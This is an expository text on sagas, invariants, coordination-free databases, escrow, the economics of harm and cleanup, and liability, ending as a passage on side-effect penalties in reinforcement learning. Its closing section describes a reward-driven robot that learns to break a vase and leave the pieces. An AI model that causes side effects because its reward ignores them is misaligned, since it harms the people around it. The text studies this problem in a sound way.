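A saga can contain only one pivot, a step that can't be undone and might fail for good. If it had two, and the first succeeded but the second failed, the saga could neither finish nor be fully undone. The reversible steps therefore come first, then the pivot, and then only steps that the program can repeat until they succeed.

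### Booking a trip

Suppose a program books a conference trip. It has to reserve a hotel room and a hire car, either of which may be unavailable but can be cancelled for free. It also has to buy a non-refundable flight, which may be sold out, and tell the host when the traveller will arrive.

A careless program might tell the host first, then buy the flight, then look for a hotel and a car. The message and the flight are both pivots, and steps that can fail come after each of them. Before sending the message, somebody would have to make sure that all three bookings will succeed. Before buying the flight, somebody would have to make sure of the hotel and the car. Looking up whether a room is free isn't enough, because another guest may take it a minute later. If the hotel and the car are each unavailable one time in twenty, independently of each other, then

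$$1-0.95^2=9.75\%$$

of the travellers who have bought a flight will lack a room, a car or both.

The better order is hotel, car, flight, message. If there is no car, the program cancels the hotel. If the flight is sold out, it cancels the hotel and the car. Once it has bought the flight, only the message remains, and it can resend that as often as necessary. Harm now has to be prevented up front at only one point, just before the program buys the flight.

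The check at that point has to cover the dates, the traveller's name and the text of the message as well as the ticket price. A saga's compensations respond to steps that fail, and buying a flight for the wrong day doesn't count as a failure. This is also the last moment when cancelling everything is free. The person checking can see the actual hotel and car, which someone approving the plan at the start could not.

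### When the order can't change

Sometimes a step needs the result of one that would ideally come later. If the car-hire company asks for a flight number, the program has to buy the flight before it can reserve the car. In surgery, nearly everything depends on the incision, so it can't wait until the other steps have succeeded. All the surgical team can do beforehand is check the instruments and the blood supply, which makes later failures less likely.

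A task may also contain two pivots that can both fail. Suppose the traveller wants to fly to another city for an opera, and neither the flight nor the opera ticket is refundable. Whichever the program buys first, the other may be sold out.

A reservation can solve this by splitting a pivot into two easier steps. If the airline and the opera house both hold seats for a day, the program can reserve both seats, which is compensatable, and then pay for both. Schuldt and colleagues describe banks that do this by setting aside an amount on a customer's card. The later transfer is then retriable, because the customer can't spend that money on something else. Colombo and Pace describe a program that makes provisional bookings while storing a list of confirmations and a list of cancellations. If it gets every booking, it runs the confirmations, and otherwise it runs the cancellations. But a payment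 for a held seat is retriable only until the hold expires, so if a website is down all day, the traveller can still end up with only one of the two tickets.

Another solution is to have an alternative that can't fail. Schuldt and colleagues allow any number of pivots in a task, as long as each leaves at least one path to the end that consists only of retriable steps. In their example, a customer buys digital goods from several merchants and already has the encrypted files, but not the keys. A coordinator handles the sale:

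1. The bank checks the payment details and reserves the money.
2. The merchants send their keys to the coordinator.
3. The coordinator writes a legally binding record that all the keys arrived in time. This is a pivot.
4. The coordinator delivers the keys to the customer. This is another pivot.
5. The bank transfers the money, and the coordinator sends the merchants a confirmation. Both steps are retriable.

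If the customer can't be reached at step 4, the coordinator can neither finish the sale nor erase the record, so it takes a different branch and notifies the customer, the merchants and the bank that the sale is off. The customer may have to pay a small service fee. Everyone involved has agreed to this ending in advance, though it isn't equivalent to doing nothing. The opera trip could work the same way if the traveller would accept a museum that never sells out.

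Alternatives can also make undoing unnecessary. Elmagarmid and colleagues noted that several database systems can often do the same job, so a transaction can survive the failure of one part. If one courier refuses the address, the bookshop can try another before it refunds anybody. Colombo and Pace call this kind of response a *reparation*. After a reparation, the saga continues as if the failed step had succeeded, whereas a compensation is meant to restore things to how they were before the step. A shop that has only some of the books in an order may do better to send those now and the rest later than to cancel everything.

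Even a well-ordered task can become unsafe when it depends on another task. Schuldt and colleagues describe a factory where engineers design a customized product while production is starting. The design process writes a list of parts and then tests the design, and the production process reads the list and makes the parts. Nothing can turn finished parts back into raw material, so if the test fails after production has started, the factory has parts for a product with no valid design. Production therefore has to wait for the test result before making any parts. Earlier production steps, such as checking the stock, can go ahead because they can be compensated.

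### When a compensation fails

Schuldt and colleagues assume that every compensation will eventually succeed if it is retried. For temporary faults this is often nearly true. If each attempt at a refund has an independent 90% chance of success, three attempts leave one refund in a thousand unpaid. But attempts aren't independent when the cause of failure is permanent, and a refund to a closed account will fail every time.

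Retrying is also dangerous when nobody can tell whether the last attempt worked. If the shop asks the bank for a refund and gets no reply, the request may have been lost, or the bank may have paid and its reply been lost. Asking again could pay the customer twice. The original steps have the same problem. *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas*, an article for software engineers, raises the possibility that a user whose trip booking fails partway will try again and book every item twice.

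The usual remedy is to make actions *idempotent*, which means that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once:

$$\gamma(\gamma(s,a),a)=\gamma(s,a).$$

Setting the stock count to 3 is idempotent but, as with the lamps, can erase later sales. Adding 1 preserves those sales, but repeating it counts a copy that doesn't exist. To handle both retries and other people's changes, the shop can send "add 1 for order 417" and have the stock program keep a list of the orders it has already restocked. The count then goes up only once, however many times the shop sends the request.

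A missing reply also complicates the stack of compensations. If the hotel doesn't answer, the program can't determine whether there is a booking to cancel. The cancellation therefore has to be harmless when there is no booking, and it has to block a delayed booking request that arrives afterwards. Otherwise that request might book a room after the program has already cancelled.

Some notations let a compensation have its own compensation. Colombo and Pace note that real examples are rare. This makes sense because undoing half a refund would return the shop to a consistent state but still leave the customer without their money.

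When retrying doesn't help, Colombo and Pace's bookshop notifies a human operator, who may be able to do what the program can't, such as post a cheque to the customer whose account is closed. The operator needs to know which steps succeeded, which compensations have run and which are still waiting. Designers can also decide in advance which mixed outcomes are acceptable. In one method from the survey, they list the permitted combinations of final states for the steps, with a separate label for a step whose compensation failed. The shop might accept an order that ends with a book still in its parcel, but not one that ends with the customer charged and no book on the way.

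The rest of the cleanup doesn't always have to wait for the operator. If the refund fails, the shop can still unpack the book and put it back on sale. If the unpacking fails, the shop can still pay the refund but shouldn't put the book back on sale, because the stock count would then include a book that nobody can sell.

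## Rules that must hold at every moment

An account holds 100, and the bank doesn't allow overdrafts. Two branches have lost contact with each other, and each has its own copy of the balance. The account's joint owners go to different branches and each ask to withdraw 60. Both branches see 100, so both pay. When the branches reconnect and combine their records, the balance is −20.

The two subtractions commute, so the balance is −20 whichever payment came first. Neither branch made a mistake on its own copy. No step failed, so a saga wouldn't have run any compensation. The bank can ask for the missing 20 and may well get it, but by then the account has been below zero.

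An *invariant* is a rule that must be true of every state. We can write it as a function $I$ that is true or false of each state, and a state $s$ is *valid* if $I(s)$ is true. A goal only has to hold at the end, so an agent can undo part of it along the way and restore it later, as Korf's macros do. Once an invariant is broken, cleanup can make the state valid again but can't undo the violation.

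In databases, "every state" means every state that others can see. Moving 30 from one account to another makes the total wrong for an instant, but this does no harm if both changes are in one transaction, because nobody else sees the state in between.

### Merging two valid results

Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, worked out when several parties can keep an invariant without consulting each other. In their model, each server runs transactions on its own copy of the data, and the servers later merge their copies. In the simplest version, a copy is a set of records and the merge $\sqcup$ is the union of two sets. For the bank, each deposit and withdrawal is a record, so merging loses neither payment:

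$$\{+100,\,-60_A\}\sqcup\{+100,\,-60_B\}=\{+100,\,-60_A,\,-60_B\}.$$

They want a system to have four properties:

- *Validity*: every copy satisfies the invariant at all times.
- *Availability*: a server carries out each transaction it receives, unless the transaction cancels itself or would make that server's own copy invalid.
- *Convergence*: servers that can communicate eventually hold the same data.
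- *Freedom from coordination*: no transaction has to wait for another or check with it.

A set of transactions is *invariant confluent* if merging two states $D_1$ and $D_2$ gives a valid state $D_1\sqcup D_2$ whenever both can develop from a common earlier state through these transactions and merges, with every state along the way valid. The theorem is that a system can have all four properties exactly when its transactions are invariant confluent.

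One direction of the proof is by construction. Each server tries a transaction on its own copy and commits it only if the result is valid. The servers exchange and merge copies whenever they can. Every local result is valid, and by assumption so is every merge.

For the other direction, suppose a system has all four properties, but merging two valid states $D_1$ and $D_2$ gives an invalid one. Suppose also that two servers lose their connection, and one receives the transactions that lead to $D_1$ while the other receives those that lead to $D_2$. The first server can't detect whether the second is active, so it has to commit, as it would if it were alone. The second server has to commit for the same reason. When the connection returns, the servers have to converge, and the merged state breaks the invariant. This contradicts the assumption that the system has all four properties.

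The bank therefore has to refuse withdrawals while the line is down, make each branch call the other before each withdrawal, never reconcile the two copies, or accept that an account is sometimes overdrawn. No program can avoid this choice. But the theorem only covers what can happen, not how often it does. If both owners had asked for 40, the account would not have been overdrawn.

### Which rules pass the test

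Whether the parties can act independently depends on the rule and the action together. Most of the following cases come from Bailis and colleagues:

| Rule | Safe without consultation | Unsafe without consultation |
|---|---|---|
| The balance never falls below zero | Depositing | Withdrawing |
| The balance never exceeds a ceiling | Withdrawing | Depositing |
| No two employees have the same ID | Removing an employee, or letting the server pick an ID | Letting a person choose a particular ID |
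| Every employee's department exists | Adding an employee, or deleting a department along with its employees | Deleting only the department |
| Order numbers have no gaps | Reading an order | Issuing the next number |
| At least one user remains | Adding a user | Removing a user |

If one office gives Stan the ID 5 while another gives it to Mary, each office's records are valid until they are merged, when two people have the same ID. The offices can avoid this by assigning IDs from separate ranges, such as numbers beginning with 1 for one office and 2 for the other. Unique usernames are harder to guarantee because people want particular names, and two people may want the same one.

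Deleting a department is unsafe because another office may be hiring somebody into it at the same time. The merged database would then have an employee in a department that doesn't exist. Deleting the department's employees along with it avoids this, because the merge deletes the new employee too. Every employee still belongs to an existing department, but the new employee is missing from the payroll, so an operation can pass the test and still produce a result nobody wanted.

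It also protects only the rules that somebody has written down. For anyone who can't list them all, Bailis and colleagues recommend a stricter method, which makes transactions behave as if they ran one at a time. That method is safe but often requires more coordination than necessary. For example, the total in a report on the day's sales depends on whether a new sale comes before or after the report. But if the only rule is that every sale in the report belongs to a known customer, the two can still run independently.

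Unnecessary coordination between distant servers greatly slows updates. Bailis and colleagues estimated that servers in Virginia and Oregon can make about 12 updates a second to the same record if they have to agree on each one. With eight data centres around the world, the rate falls to slightly over two a second.

They then applied their test to TPC-C, a standard benchmark based on a wholesaler's orders. Ten of its twelve rules passed. The other two require order numbers to be consecutive. Their program gives each order a temporary ID, does nearly all the work under that ID, and takes the real number from a counter on a single server just before committing. Servers never have to wait for each other, and the program spends less than 0.2% of its processing time waiting to assign numbers.

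On eight servers, this design handled 640,000 orders a second, while a version with ordinary locks levelled off at 40,000. The version with locks reached over 87,000 when the orders were spread across more warehouses and collided less often. On 200 servers, the new design handled 12.7 million orders a second, about 25 times the best earlier result. The eight-server comparison is fairer because both versions ran in the same system.

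The benchmark may make independence look easier than it is. Bailis and colleagues examined 14 other workloads and found no such rules in the transactions of nine, but they thought the specifications had probably left some out. Still, as with the order numbers, a rule that fails the test doesn't require every step of a task to wait, and often only one small step must.

### Conclusions that have to be withdrawn

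Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, describe a theorem that draws a similar line. CALM stands for "consistency as logical monotonicity". A program $P$ is *monotonic* if additional information never removes any of its conclusions:

$$\text{if } S\subseteq T,\text{ then } P(S)\subseteq P(T).$$

According to the CALM theorem, a program can run on several machines without coordination and give the same results whatever order messages arrive in if and only if it is monotonic.

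Deadlock detection and garbage collection show the difference. A *deadlock* is a circle of transactions in which each waits for the next. A machine that finds such a circle can report it immediately, because information about more waiting transactions can only reveal more circles. *Garbage collection* deletes objects that the running program can no longer reach. A machine that has no record of a path to an object must check with all the others before deleting it, because another machine may hold the missing link, and finding that link after the deletion would be too late.

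Programmers can sometimes make a task monotonic by redesigning it. An online shopping cart can store additions and removals as two lists that only grow, so servers can merge them in any order. Checkout can't work this way, because an item that arrives afterwards would be missing from the order. One solution is for the servers to coordinate only at checkout. Another is for the customer's browser to send a list of all earlier changes with the checkout request, so the server can wait for any it hasn't received.

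CALM is about whether machines agree, while invariant confluence is about whether a rule holds. The bank's list of withdrawals only grows, so both branches eventually agree that the balance is −20, even though that balance breaks the rule. The conclusion "there is enough money for this payment" isn't monotonic, and each branch acted on it before it had a record of the other payment.

*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) combines both tests in one framework, which also covers systems that may choose among several permitted results. In this framework, a decision is *fateful* if it rules out a possibility that none of the remaining ones includes, and only fateful decisions need coordination. Suppose three people vote, and the first two ballots are split between Ann and Ben. An official can safely announce "no majority yet", because any final result will build on it. Announcing "nobody has won"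 as the final result is fateful, because it shuts out the third ballot. If the first two ballots were both for Ann, the official could declare her the winner without waiting for the third.

### Breaking the rule and apologising

Many businesses don't coordinate even when these theorems show that they can't keep their rules without it. *Building on Quicksand* (Helland and Campbell, 2009) defends this practice and describes computing as memories, guesses and apologies. A server's memories are its records of what it has seen, its promises are guesses based on those records, and the business apologises when a guess is wrong. The theorem of Bailis and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because such a business has given up validity. It has replaced a rule like "no account is ever overdrawn" with something like "few accounts are overdrawn, and the bank deals with those that are".

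Airlines do this when they sell more tickets than there are seats. Suppose an airline sells 105 tickets for a plane with 100 seats, and each passenger independently has a 10% chance of not turning up. Too many people will turn up for about 1.7% of flights, and the airline will turn away about one passenger per 43 flights. In return, it sells five more tickets on every flight. The real odds are probably worse, since people who travel together also miss flights together.

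Apologies work best when one item is as good as another. A passenger who can't board usually wants to reach the destination and can take a later plane, and a hotel guest who booked a room with a king-size bed rarely minds which one it is. Helland and Campbell contrast a Harry Potter novel with a Gutenberg Bible. A shop can promise the novel from a rough stock count, but it has to be sure it has the Bible before promising it, because a refund won't get a disappointed collector another copy.

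The amount at stake matters too. In another of their examples, a bank lets any server clear a cheque for less than $10,000 on its own but consults all the servers about larger ones. This limits the loss on each cheque but not the total loss, so a bank might also want to limit how many cheques a server can clear while it is out of contact with the others.

Whether an apology is fair can depend on who bears the loss. Suppose a customer with $1,000 deposits a relative's cheque for $100, and the bank makes the money available immediately. If the cheque bounces, the bank takes back the $100 and charges a $30 fee, leaving the customer with $970. Helland and Campbell note that the bank bases its decision on the customer's good standing, partly because the customer is more likely to cover the loss than the bank is. A risk is easier to call acceptable when someone else bears the loss. US law gives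 airline passengers some protection against this by entitling many of those bumped from a flight against their will to a multiple of their fare, up to a cap.

An apology also has to reach the right person in the right form. In a field experiment on 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had been late, Halperin, Ho and colleagues (*Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, 2019) found that whether an apology helped or backfired depended on how the company made it. When a shop has sold an item it doesn't have, Hellerstein and Alvaro suggest sending a coupon with the apology.

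Cleaning up afterward isn't enough when the first violation does serious harm. If two nurses who can't see each other's notes each give a patient the maximum daily dose of a drug, they can't take back the second dose. The nurses need a shared record, or a rule about which of them may give the drug.

### Splitting a budget in advance

Banks and shops can often avoid both the waiting and the apologies by dividing up what they have beforehand. This method is called *escrow*. Suppose a quantity stands at $n$ and must not fall below $m$. Give each party $i$ the right to subtract up to $r_i$, where all these rights together come to no more than $n-m$. If each party actually subtracts $d_i\le r_i$, then

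$$n-\sum_i d_i\;\ge\; n-\sum_i r_i\;\ge\; m.$$

If each party stays within its own share, the rule for the total holds, so each has to check only its own share. The parties need to consult each other when they divide the rights, but not each time they use them.

In an example adapted from *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015), a counter stands at 40 and must not fall below 10. That leaves 30 rights to subtract 1, which three servers can split evenly. Subtracting 5 uses up five rights, and adding 5 creates five new ones. A server without enough rights for a subtraction has to refuse it or get more rights from another server. Programmers can use the ready-made counter described in *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018), which keeps track of the rights.

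If the bank had given each branch 50 of the account's 100, both could have paid out 40 without a call. But neither could have paid 60, although the account could have covered one such payment. Escrow can therefore block a request that the total would cover, because part of the total is held elsewhere. Helland and Campbell describe a shop with 1,000 books and two servers that may each sell 500. The shop never sells a book it doesn't have, but one server may turn customers away while the other still has books to sell. A shop that wants to avoid this can also allow some overbooking.

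Escrow began as a method for letting transactions in a single central database overlap instead of waiting for each other's locks. The database tracks the worst result the pending transactions could produce. With 100 in the account and a withdrawal of 60 pending, a second withdrawal of 30 can go ahead, but one of 60 has to wait. If the first transaction fails, the database adds the 60 back.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) applies escrow to AI agents that delegate work to one another and share a budget. Spending isn't monotonic, because a unit that one agent spends is no longer available to the rest. The protocol therefore gives each agent an exclusive share in advance, and tracks who delegated what and which payments remain to be settled. Suppose an agent with $500 gives three helpers $100 each and keeps $200. A helper that loses contact and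 keeps buying things can't spend more than $100. The limit reduces the size of a mistake but doesn't make one less likely, since the helper can still spend its whole share on the wrong things.

Escrow can't divide a single item, so only one server can have the right to sell a particular concert seat. Ticket websites usually hold the seat for a few minutes while the buyer pays. Helland and Campbell explain that the hold has to expire because touts could otherwise tie up the best seats at no cost, resell some at a profit and release the rest.

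Even a perfect division covers only what is recorded in the computer. In another of Helland and Campbell's examples, a shop has one copy of a book left and promises it to exactly one customer. A forklift in the warehouse then runs over the book, and the shop still has to apologise to the customer.

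## Harm done before the cleanup, and how to weigh it

Most mistakes don't break a rule that has to hold at every moment. People can usually tolerate a wrong price or a wet floor for a while. Whether cleanup is enough therefore depends on how much harm builds up before it, which even perfect restoration doesn't undo.

### What restoration misses

Some harm grows for as long as the mistake lasts, though not always at a steady rate. A shop that charges too little on its website loses about the same amount every hour. Mould that doubles its area every day covers about a thousand times its original area after ten days, but only 32 times after five. An unplugged freezer does no harm for the first few hours, and then everything in it spoils. Noticing the mistake in half the time halves the shop's losses and avoids about 97% of the mould, but it may save all the food or none of it.

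How long an error goes unnoticed depends partly on who gains from it. Overcharged customers tend to complain, but undercharged customers may not notice or may keep quiet, so an undercharge can last much longer.

Regular inspections shorten the wait. If errors occur at random moments and someone looks every $T$ hours, an error lasts $T/2$ hours on average before the inspector finds it. Let each inspection cost $m$, let $e$ be the average number of new errors per hour, and let each error do harm $h$ per hour. The cost per hour is then roughly

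$$\frac{m}{T}+\frac{e\,h\,T}{2},\qquad\text{which is lowest when } T=\sqrt{\frac{2m}{e\,h}}.$$

If an inspection costs 10, an error occurs once every 200 hours, and an uncorrected error does 40 of harm an hour, the best interval between inspections is 10 hours. If the harm were four times as great, the best interval would be 5 hours.

Disclosure works differently, because the harm starts when the wrong person reads something, and cleanup can't undo that. Acting quickly can still prevent it. If a file published by mistake attracts one reader every ten hours on average, removing it after an hour leaves about a 10% chance that somebody has seen it. Once somebody has, the remaining harm depends on the kind of information disclosed. Changing a stolen password makes it useless, but a patient has no similar remedy for a leaked diagnosis.

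It may also be impossible to tell whether the cleanup worked. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a loss can be irreparable because nothing would restore the earlier situation, because what can be done isn't enough, or because outsiders can never know whether it was enough. Someone who received the diagnosis may have deleted every copy, but the patient has no way to check.

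Wrong information causes harm when somebody acts on it. If an exam board gives a student too low a grade but corrects it before universities choose their students, the student suffers only some worry. If the board corrects it a week after the last place has been filled, the correction helps much less. In this case, how long the error lasts matters less than whether a deadline passes before the board corrects it.

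People are also reluctant to reverse a decision once they have put work into it. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) discusses a US case about a building project whose environmental review was inadequate. The judge, Stephen Breyer, argued that officials are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than one that has barely started. A proper review that arrives late may therefore change nothing, even though the building could still be torn down.

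Errors can also repeat. A program that uses the wrong tax rate on one invoice will use it on the next thousand, and each of those invoices may go to a different customer.

### Comparing a check with a cleanup

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows how these harms affect the choice. Let $p$ be the chance that an action is wrong, $h$ the harm per hour, $t$ the hours until someone has repaired it, $k$ the cost of the cleanup and $r$ the residue. A check that costs $c$ and catches a share $q$ of the errors pays for itself, on average, when

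$$q\,p\,(h\,t+k+r)>c.$$

A clerk updates prices on a shop's website, and one change in 200 is wrong. A wrong price costs the shop $40 an hour for three hours, and putting it right costs $60. A colleague could catch every error by checking each change first, at a cost of $2. The shop's average loss per change without the check is

$$0.005\times(40\times 3+60)=\$0.90,$$

so it should let the clerk go ahead and correct the occasional mistake. If each mistake also revealed a supplier's confidential terms and lost the shop $10,000, the average loss would be $50.90. The $2 check would then be a bargain, and would still pay if it caught only one error in 25.

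The check becomes worthwhile once the residue exceeds $220. Even with no residue, it is worthwhile if wrong prices last longer than eight and a half hours. A shop that usually finds errors the same afternoon may therefore need a check on Friday evening if nobody looks at the website until Monday.

The cost $c$ should include any harm the check does. Here the check delays 199 correct changes for every wrong one, and some of the correct changes may be urgent.

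The residue is often the hardest number to estimate. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, points out that there may be no sum of money that would compensate someone for lung cancer. Taken literally, that would make $r$ infinite and justify any precaution, however expensive, against the slightest risk. Yet smokers accept that risk. Sunstein argues that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, differ in kind from a loss of money, but that this doesn't make them infinitely bad or stop people from making trade-offs. One way around the problem is to work out the threshold first. The shop doesn't need to know exactly what a supplier's trust is worth if it is confident that it's worth more than $220.

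### Errors that come together

The result changes if the clerk makes 100 price changes before anyone looks. If the errors are independent, checking all 100 costs $200 and saves only $90 on average, so cleanup is still cheaper. But perhaps the clerk makes errors only by misreading the instructions, which happens once in 200 batches and makes every price in the batch wrong. The average loss is still $90 per batch, since

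$$0.005\times 100\times 180=90.$$

Now spending $2 to check the first price would reveal the misunderstanding and prevent nearly all of that loss. Checking every price would still cost more than it saved.

A bad batch can also overwhelm the people who have to repair it. If one person needs three hours for each price, the first is right after three hours and the last after 300. The wrong prices then last for 15,150 hours in total:

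$$3\times(1+2+\dots+100)=15{,}150.$$

At $40 an hour plus $60 per repair, the batch costs the shop $612,000, compared with $18,000 if it could repair all the prices at the same time. The average loss per batch rises to $3,060. A shop that relies on cleanup therefore needs to know how many errors it can repair at once, as well as how fast it can repair one.

Errors with a common cause are sometimes easier to repair, because one command may correct all 100 prices. If the correction takes three hours and costs $60 in total, the loss is $12,060. The average loss of about $60 per batch is still thirty times the cost of checking the first price.

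Averages also don't distinguish many small losses from one large one. The shop can treat an occasional loss of $180 as a running cost, but a loss of $612,000 might close it. Insurers can spread independent losses over many customers, but Mäler notes that pooling can't reduce the cost of bearing risks that are highly correlated across a population. A company that runs the same faulty program in all its branches has the same problem.

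A check can fail for the same reason the work did. If the colleague reads the same misleading instructions, the wrong prices will look right to them. A check that has caught every random slip for years can still miss an error that affects the whole batch.

### The value of waiting

The shop knew how often the clerk made mistakes, but in other cases someone who waits will learn whether an action is a mistake. Arrow and Fisher (1974) analysed such decisions about the environment in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. Arrow and Fisher's example, as Sunstein describes it, is a virgin redwood forest that the authorities can keep for recreation or open to loggers.

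An example with simpler numbers shows the reasoning. Developing a piece of land yields 5 now and 10 later. Keeping it wild yields nothing now and either 0 or 30 later, with equal probability. The owner finds out which before making the second decision.

| Choice | If wild land is worth 0 | If wild land is worth 30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop irreversibly | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Keep it wild whatever happens | 0 | 30 | 15 |
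| Wait, then choose | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Develop, then restore if it is worth 30, at cost $k$ | 15 | $35-k$ | $25-k/2$ |

An owner who compared only the first two rows would be indifferent between them. But an owner who waits can develop the land if it proves worthless as a wilderness and keep it if it proves valuable, which yields 20 on average. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, calculates the benefit of being able to choose later. If $D$ is the later value of development and $W$ the later value of wild land, it is

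$$E[\max(D,W)]-\max(E[D],E[W])=20-15=5,$$

where $E$ means the average over the possible outcomes. This can never be negative, because choosing after learning the outcome is at least as good as choosing before.

Economists call this amount *quasi-option value*, or often just *option value*. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If the owner never learned what the wild land was worth, waiting would yield no more than 15 on average.

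An owner who waits also gives up the 5 that development would have yielded now. If that figure were 8, development would yield 18 in all and waiting would be only 2 better, although the information would still be worth 5 to an owner who waited. Fisher treated this environmental measure as equivalent to one that economists use for business investments. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the two. The environmental measure is the value of learning if the land stays wild, here 5, and the business measure is the net value of keeping it wild, here 2. If development yielded more than 10 now, the owner should develop at once.

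The last row of the table applies when the owner can restore the land. Developing first yields $25-k/2$ on average, so the owner should develop if $k$ is below 10, despite a 50% chance of having to reverse the decision. If $k$ is between 10 and 20, the owner should wait, but an owner who has already developed valuable land should restore it. A cleanup can therefore be well worth doing even when acting first was the wrong choice. If $k$ is above 20, restoring the land costs more than it gains, so the development is effectively irreversible. If restored land is worth less than untouched land, the difference counts as residue, and the owner should add it to $k$.

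Often nobody knows in advance whether restoration will work. If restoration costs 4 and has a chance $u$ of proving impossible, developing first yields $23-8u$ on average, which is better than waiting only if $u$ is below 37.5%. This assumes that the owner learns whether restoration is possible before paying for it. Mäler proves more generally that the best amount of development falls as the chance of irreversibility rises, even if no further information will arrive.

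The case for holding back is weaker when the owner can choose how much to develop and can restore each acre at the same cost. Mäler shows that expecting better information can then reduce a large initial development but increase a small one. Mäler suggests that this may explain why scholars disagree about whether uncertainty is a reason to cut greenhouse gas emissions faster. They may also disagree because acting and waiting both cause irreversible losses. Sunstein notes that the gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, but that money spent on equipment to reduce them can't be recovered either. The people who pay to keep the choice open may also be those who can least afford it.

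### Safety rules or liability

The owner of the land gets both the gains and the losses, but when the harm falls on somebody else, the person who acts may not take enough care. The law can respond with safety rules, in which a regulator requires certain precautions in advance, or with liability, which makes people pay for harm they have done. Liability compensates victims, and the prospect of paying also makes people more careful. Liability lets the people who might cause the harm choose their own precautions.

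Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, bases the choice between them on four conditions:

- *Who knows the risk.* Liability works better if the people who carry on the activity understand its dangers better than the authorities do, and rules work better if the authorities know more.
- *Whether the injurer can pay.* A company with $100,000 can't lose more than that, so liability gives it little reason to prevent damage of $10 million.
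- *Whether a suit is likely.* People may not sue if the harm is spread thinly over many victims or is hard to trace to its source.
- *Administrative cost.* Courts have to deal only with cases where someone claims harm, while inspectors also have to visit firms that never do any.

Shavell concludes that the law broadly follows this pattern. It controls ordinary accidents mainly through liability, and major hazards to health and the environment largely through rules.

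*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) works out how these conditions interact. The numbers below are made up to fit that model. Spending $x$ on care reduces a firm's chance of an accident to $1/(1+x)$. An accident does harm of 100 at a safe firm and 4,900 at a dangerous one. The regulator can't tell the two firms apart, so it must set the same rule for both. The total cost is what a firm spends on care plus the average harm it does.

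| Method | Care by safe firm | Care by dangerous firm | Average total cost per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability, when victims always sue and firms can pay | 9 | 69 | 79 |
| Best single safety rule | 49 | 49 | 99 |
| Liability, when victims sue one time in four | 4 | 34 | 99 |
| Liability, when victims always sue but each firm has only 100 | 9 | 9 | 259 |
| Rule of 9 plus liability, when victims sue one time in four | 9 | 34 | 96.5 |

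Liability works perfectly in the first case because each firm knows its own risk and expects to pay for all the harm it does. The safety rule is better if victims sue less than a quarter of the time. It is also much better if the dangerous firm can't pay, because that firm then takes no more care than the safe firm.

Combining the rule with liability can be better than using either alone. The rule makes the safe firm take enough care, while the threat of a suit makes the dangerous firm do more than the rule requires. The rule can then be less strict than it would need to be alone, so the safe firm doesn't spend money on care it doesn't need. But if the dangerous firm has only 100 to lose, adding liability to the stricter rule makes no difference.

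In this model, courts make no mistakes. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue that when courts make mistakes, the risk of an unpredictable lawsuit can discourage firms from useful activities, including innovation. It may then be better to find out beforehand how risky a firm is and set safety standards accordingly.

Shavell's conditions also apply to promises to clean up. A contractor's promise to repair any damage is worth little if the contractor couldn't afford the repair or nobody could prove who caused the damage.

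### Irreversible and serious harms

One objection is that this gives irreversibility too much weight. Sunstein points out that neither having a wisdom tooth out nor clearing a tiny wood with no wildlife calls for special precautions, though both are irreversible. A reversible act can also be ruinous. If a bank freezes a company's account by mistake, it can unfreeze the account a month later with all the money still there, but by then the company may have missed its payroll and lost its staff.

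The objection is right that irreversibility alone is a poor guide. In the cost comparison, it means only that some loss will remain after the cleanup, and that loss could be ten cents or ten million dollars. Even when harm is reversible, we still need to know how much damage it does in the meantime and how much it costs to reverse.

The word "irreversible" also has thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, which Manson (2007) distinguishes, asking whether each only describes a change or also implies a value judgment. People who call the loss of a forest irreversible often mean both that it won't come back and that this is terrible. Both claims may be true, but each needs its own evidence.

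Sunstein suggests treating irreversibility as something that makes a serious harm worse but doesn't make a trivial one serious. US courts do something similar when someone asks them to stop an activity before a trial. The person must show that the harm would be both irreparable and serious. Some appeals courts used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption in 1987, but added that such damage is often permanent and that, when it is likely, the balance of harms will usually favour stopping the activity.

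Even the courts that used the presumption made an exception when stopping the activity would irreparably damage the environment. For example, if loggers need a road to remove diseased trees, a court that closes the road to protect the forest may let the disease spread.

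## Penalising an agent for the changes it leaves behind

Liability makes people more careful by charging them for the harm they do. Researchers have tried something similar in *reinforcement learning*, where a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most numerical reward. If the designer rewards only the task, side effects don't reduce the agent's reward, while cleaning them up may take time.

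Suppose a robot earns 50 for carrying a box across a room and loses 1 for each step, and a vase stands on the direct path:

| Behaviour | Steps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk through the vase | 6 | 44 |
| Walk around it | 8 | 42 |
| Walk through it and sweep up the pieces | 11 | 39 |

The robot learns to break the vase and leave the pieces on the floor. A penalty of 10 for breaking the vase would make the robot walk around it, but the designer would also have to add penalties for harming the carpet, the cat and everything else in the room. This is the *side effects problem*. Weld and Etzioni's planner has it too, because somebody has to write each of its *dont-disturb* and *restore* rules.

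Such rules work well for a mess that somebody foresaw. The coding assistant that *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes must delete its temporary files and check that they are gone before it reports success. But nobody can write a check like this for every possible mistake. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a test in which agents used Microsoft's Azure cloud service, GPT-5 deleted a virtual machine by mistake and could not recover it.

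### A broken egg and a burning kitchen

A more general approach is to charge the agent for any change and let it decide which changes are worth the price. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent at each step the total reward

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}),$$

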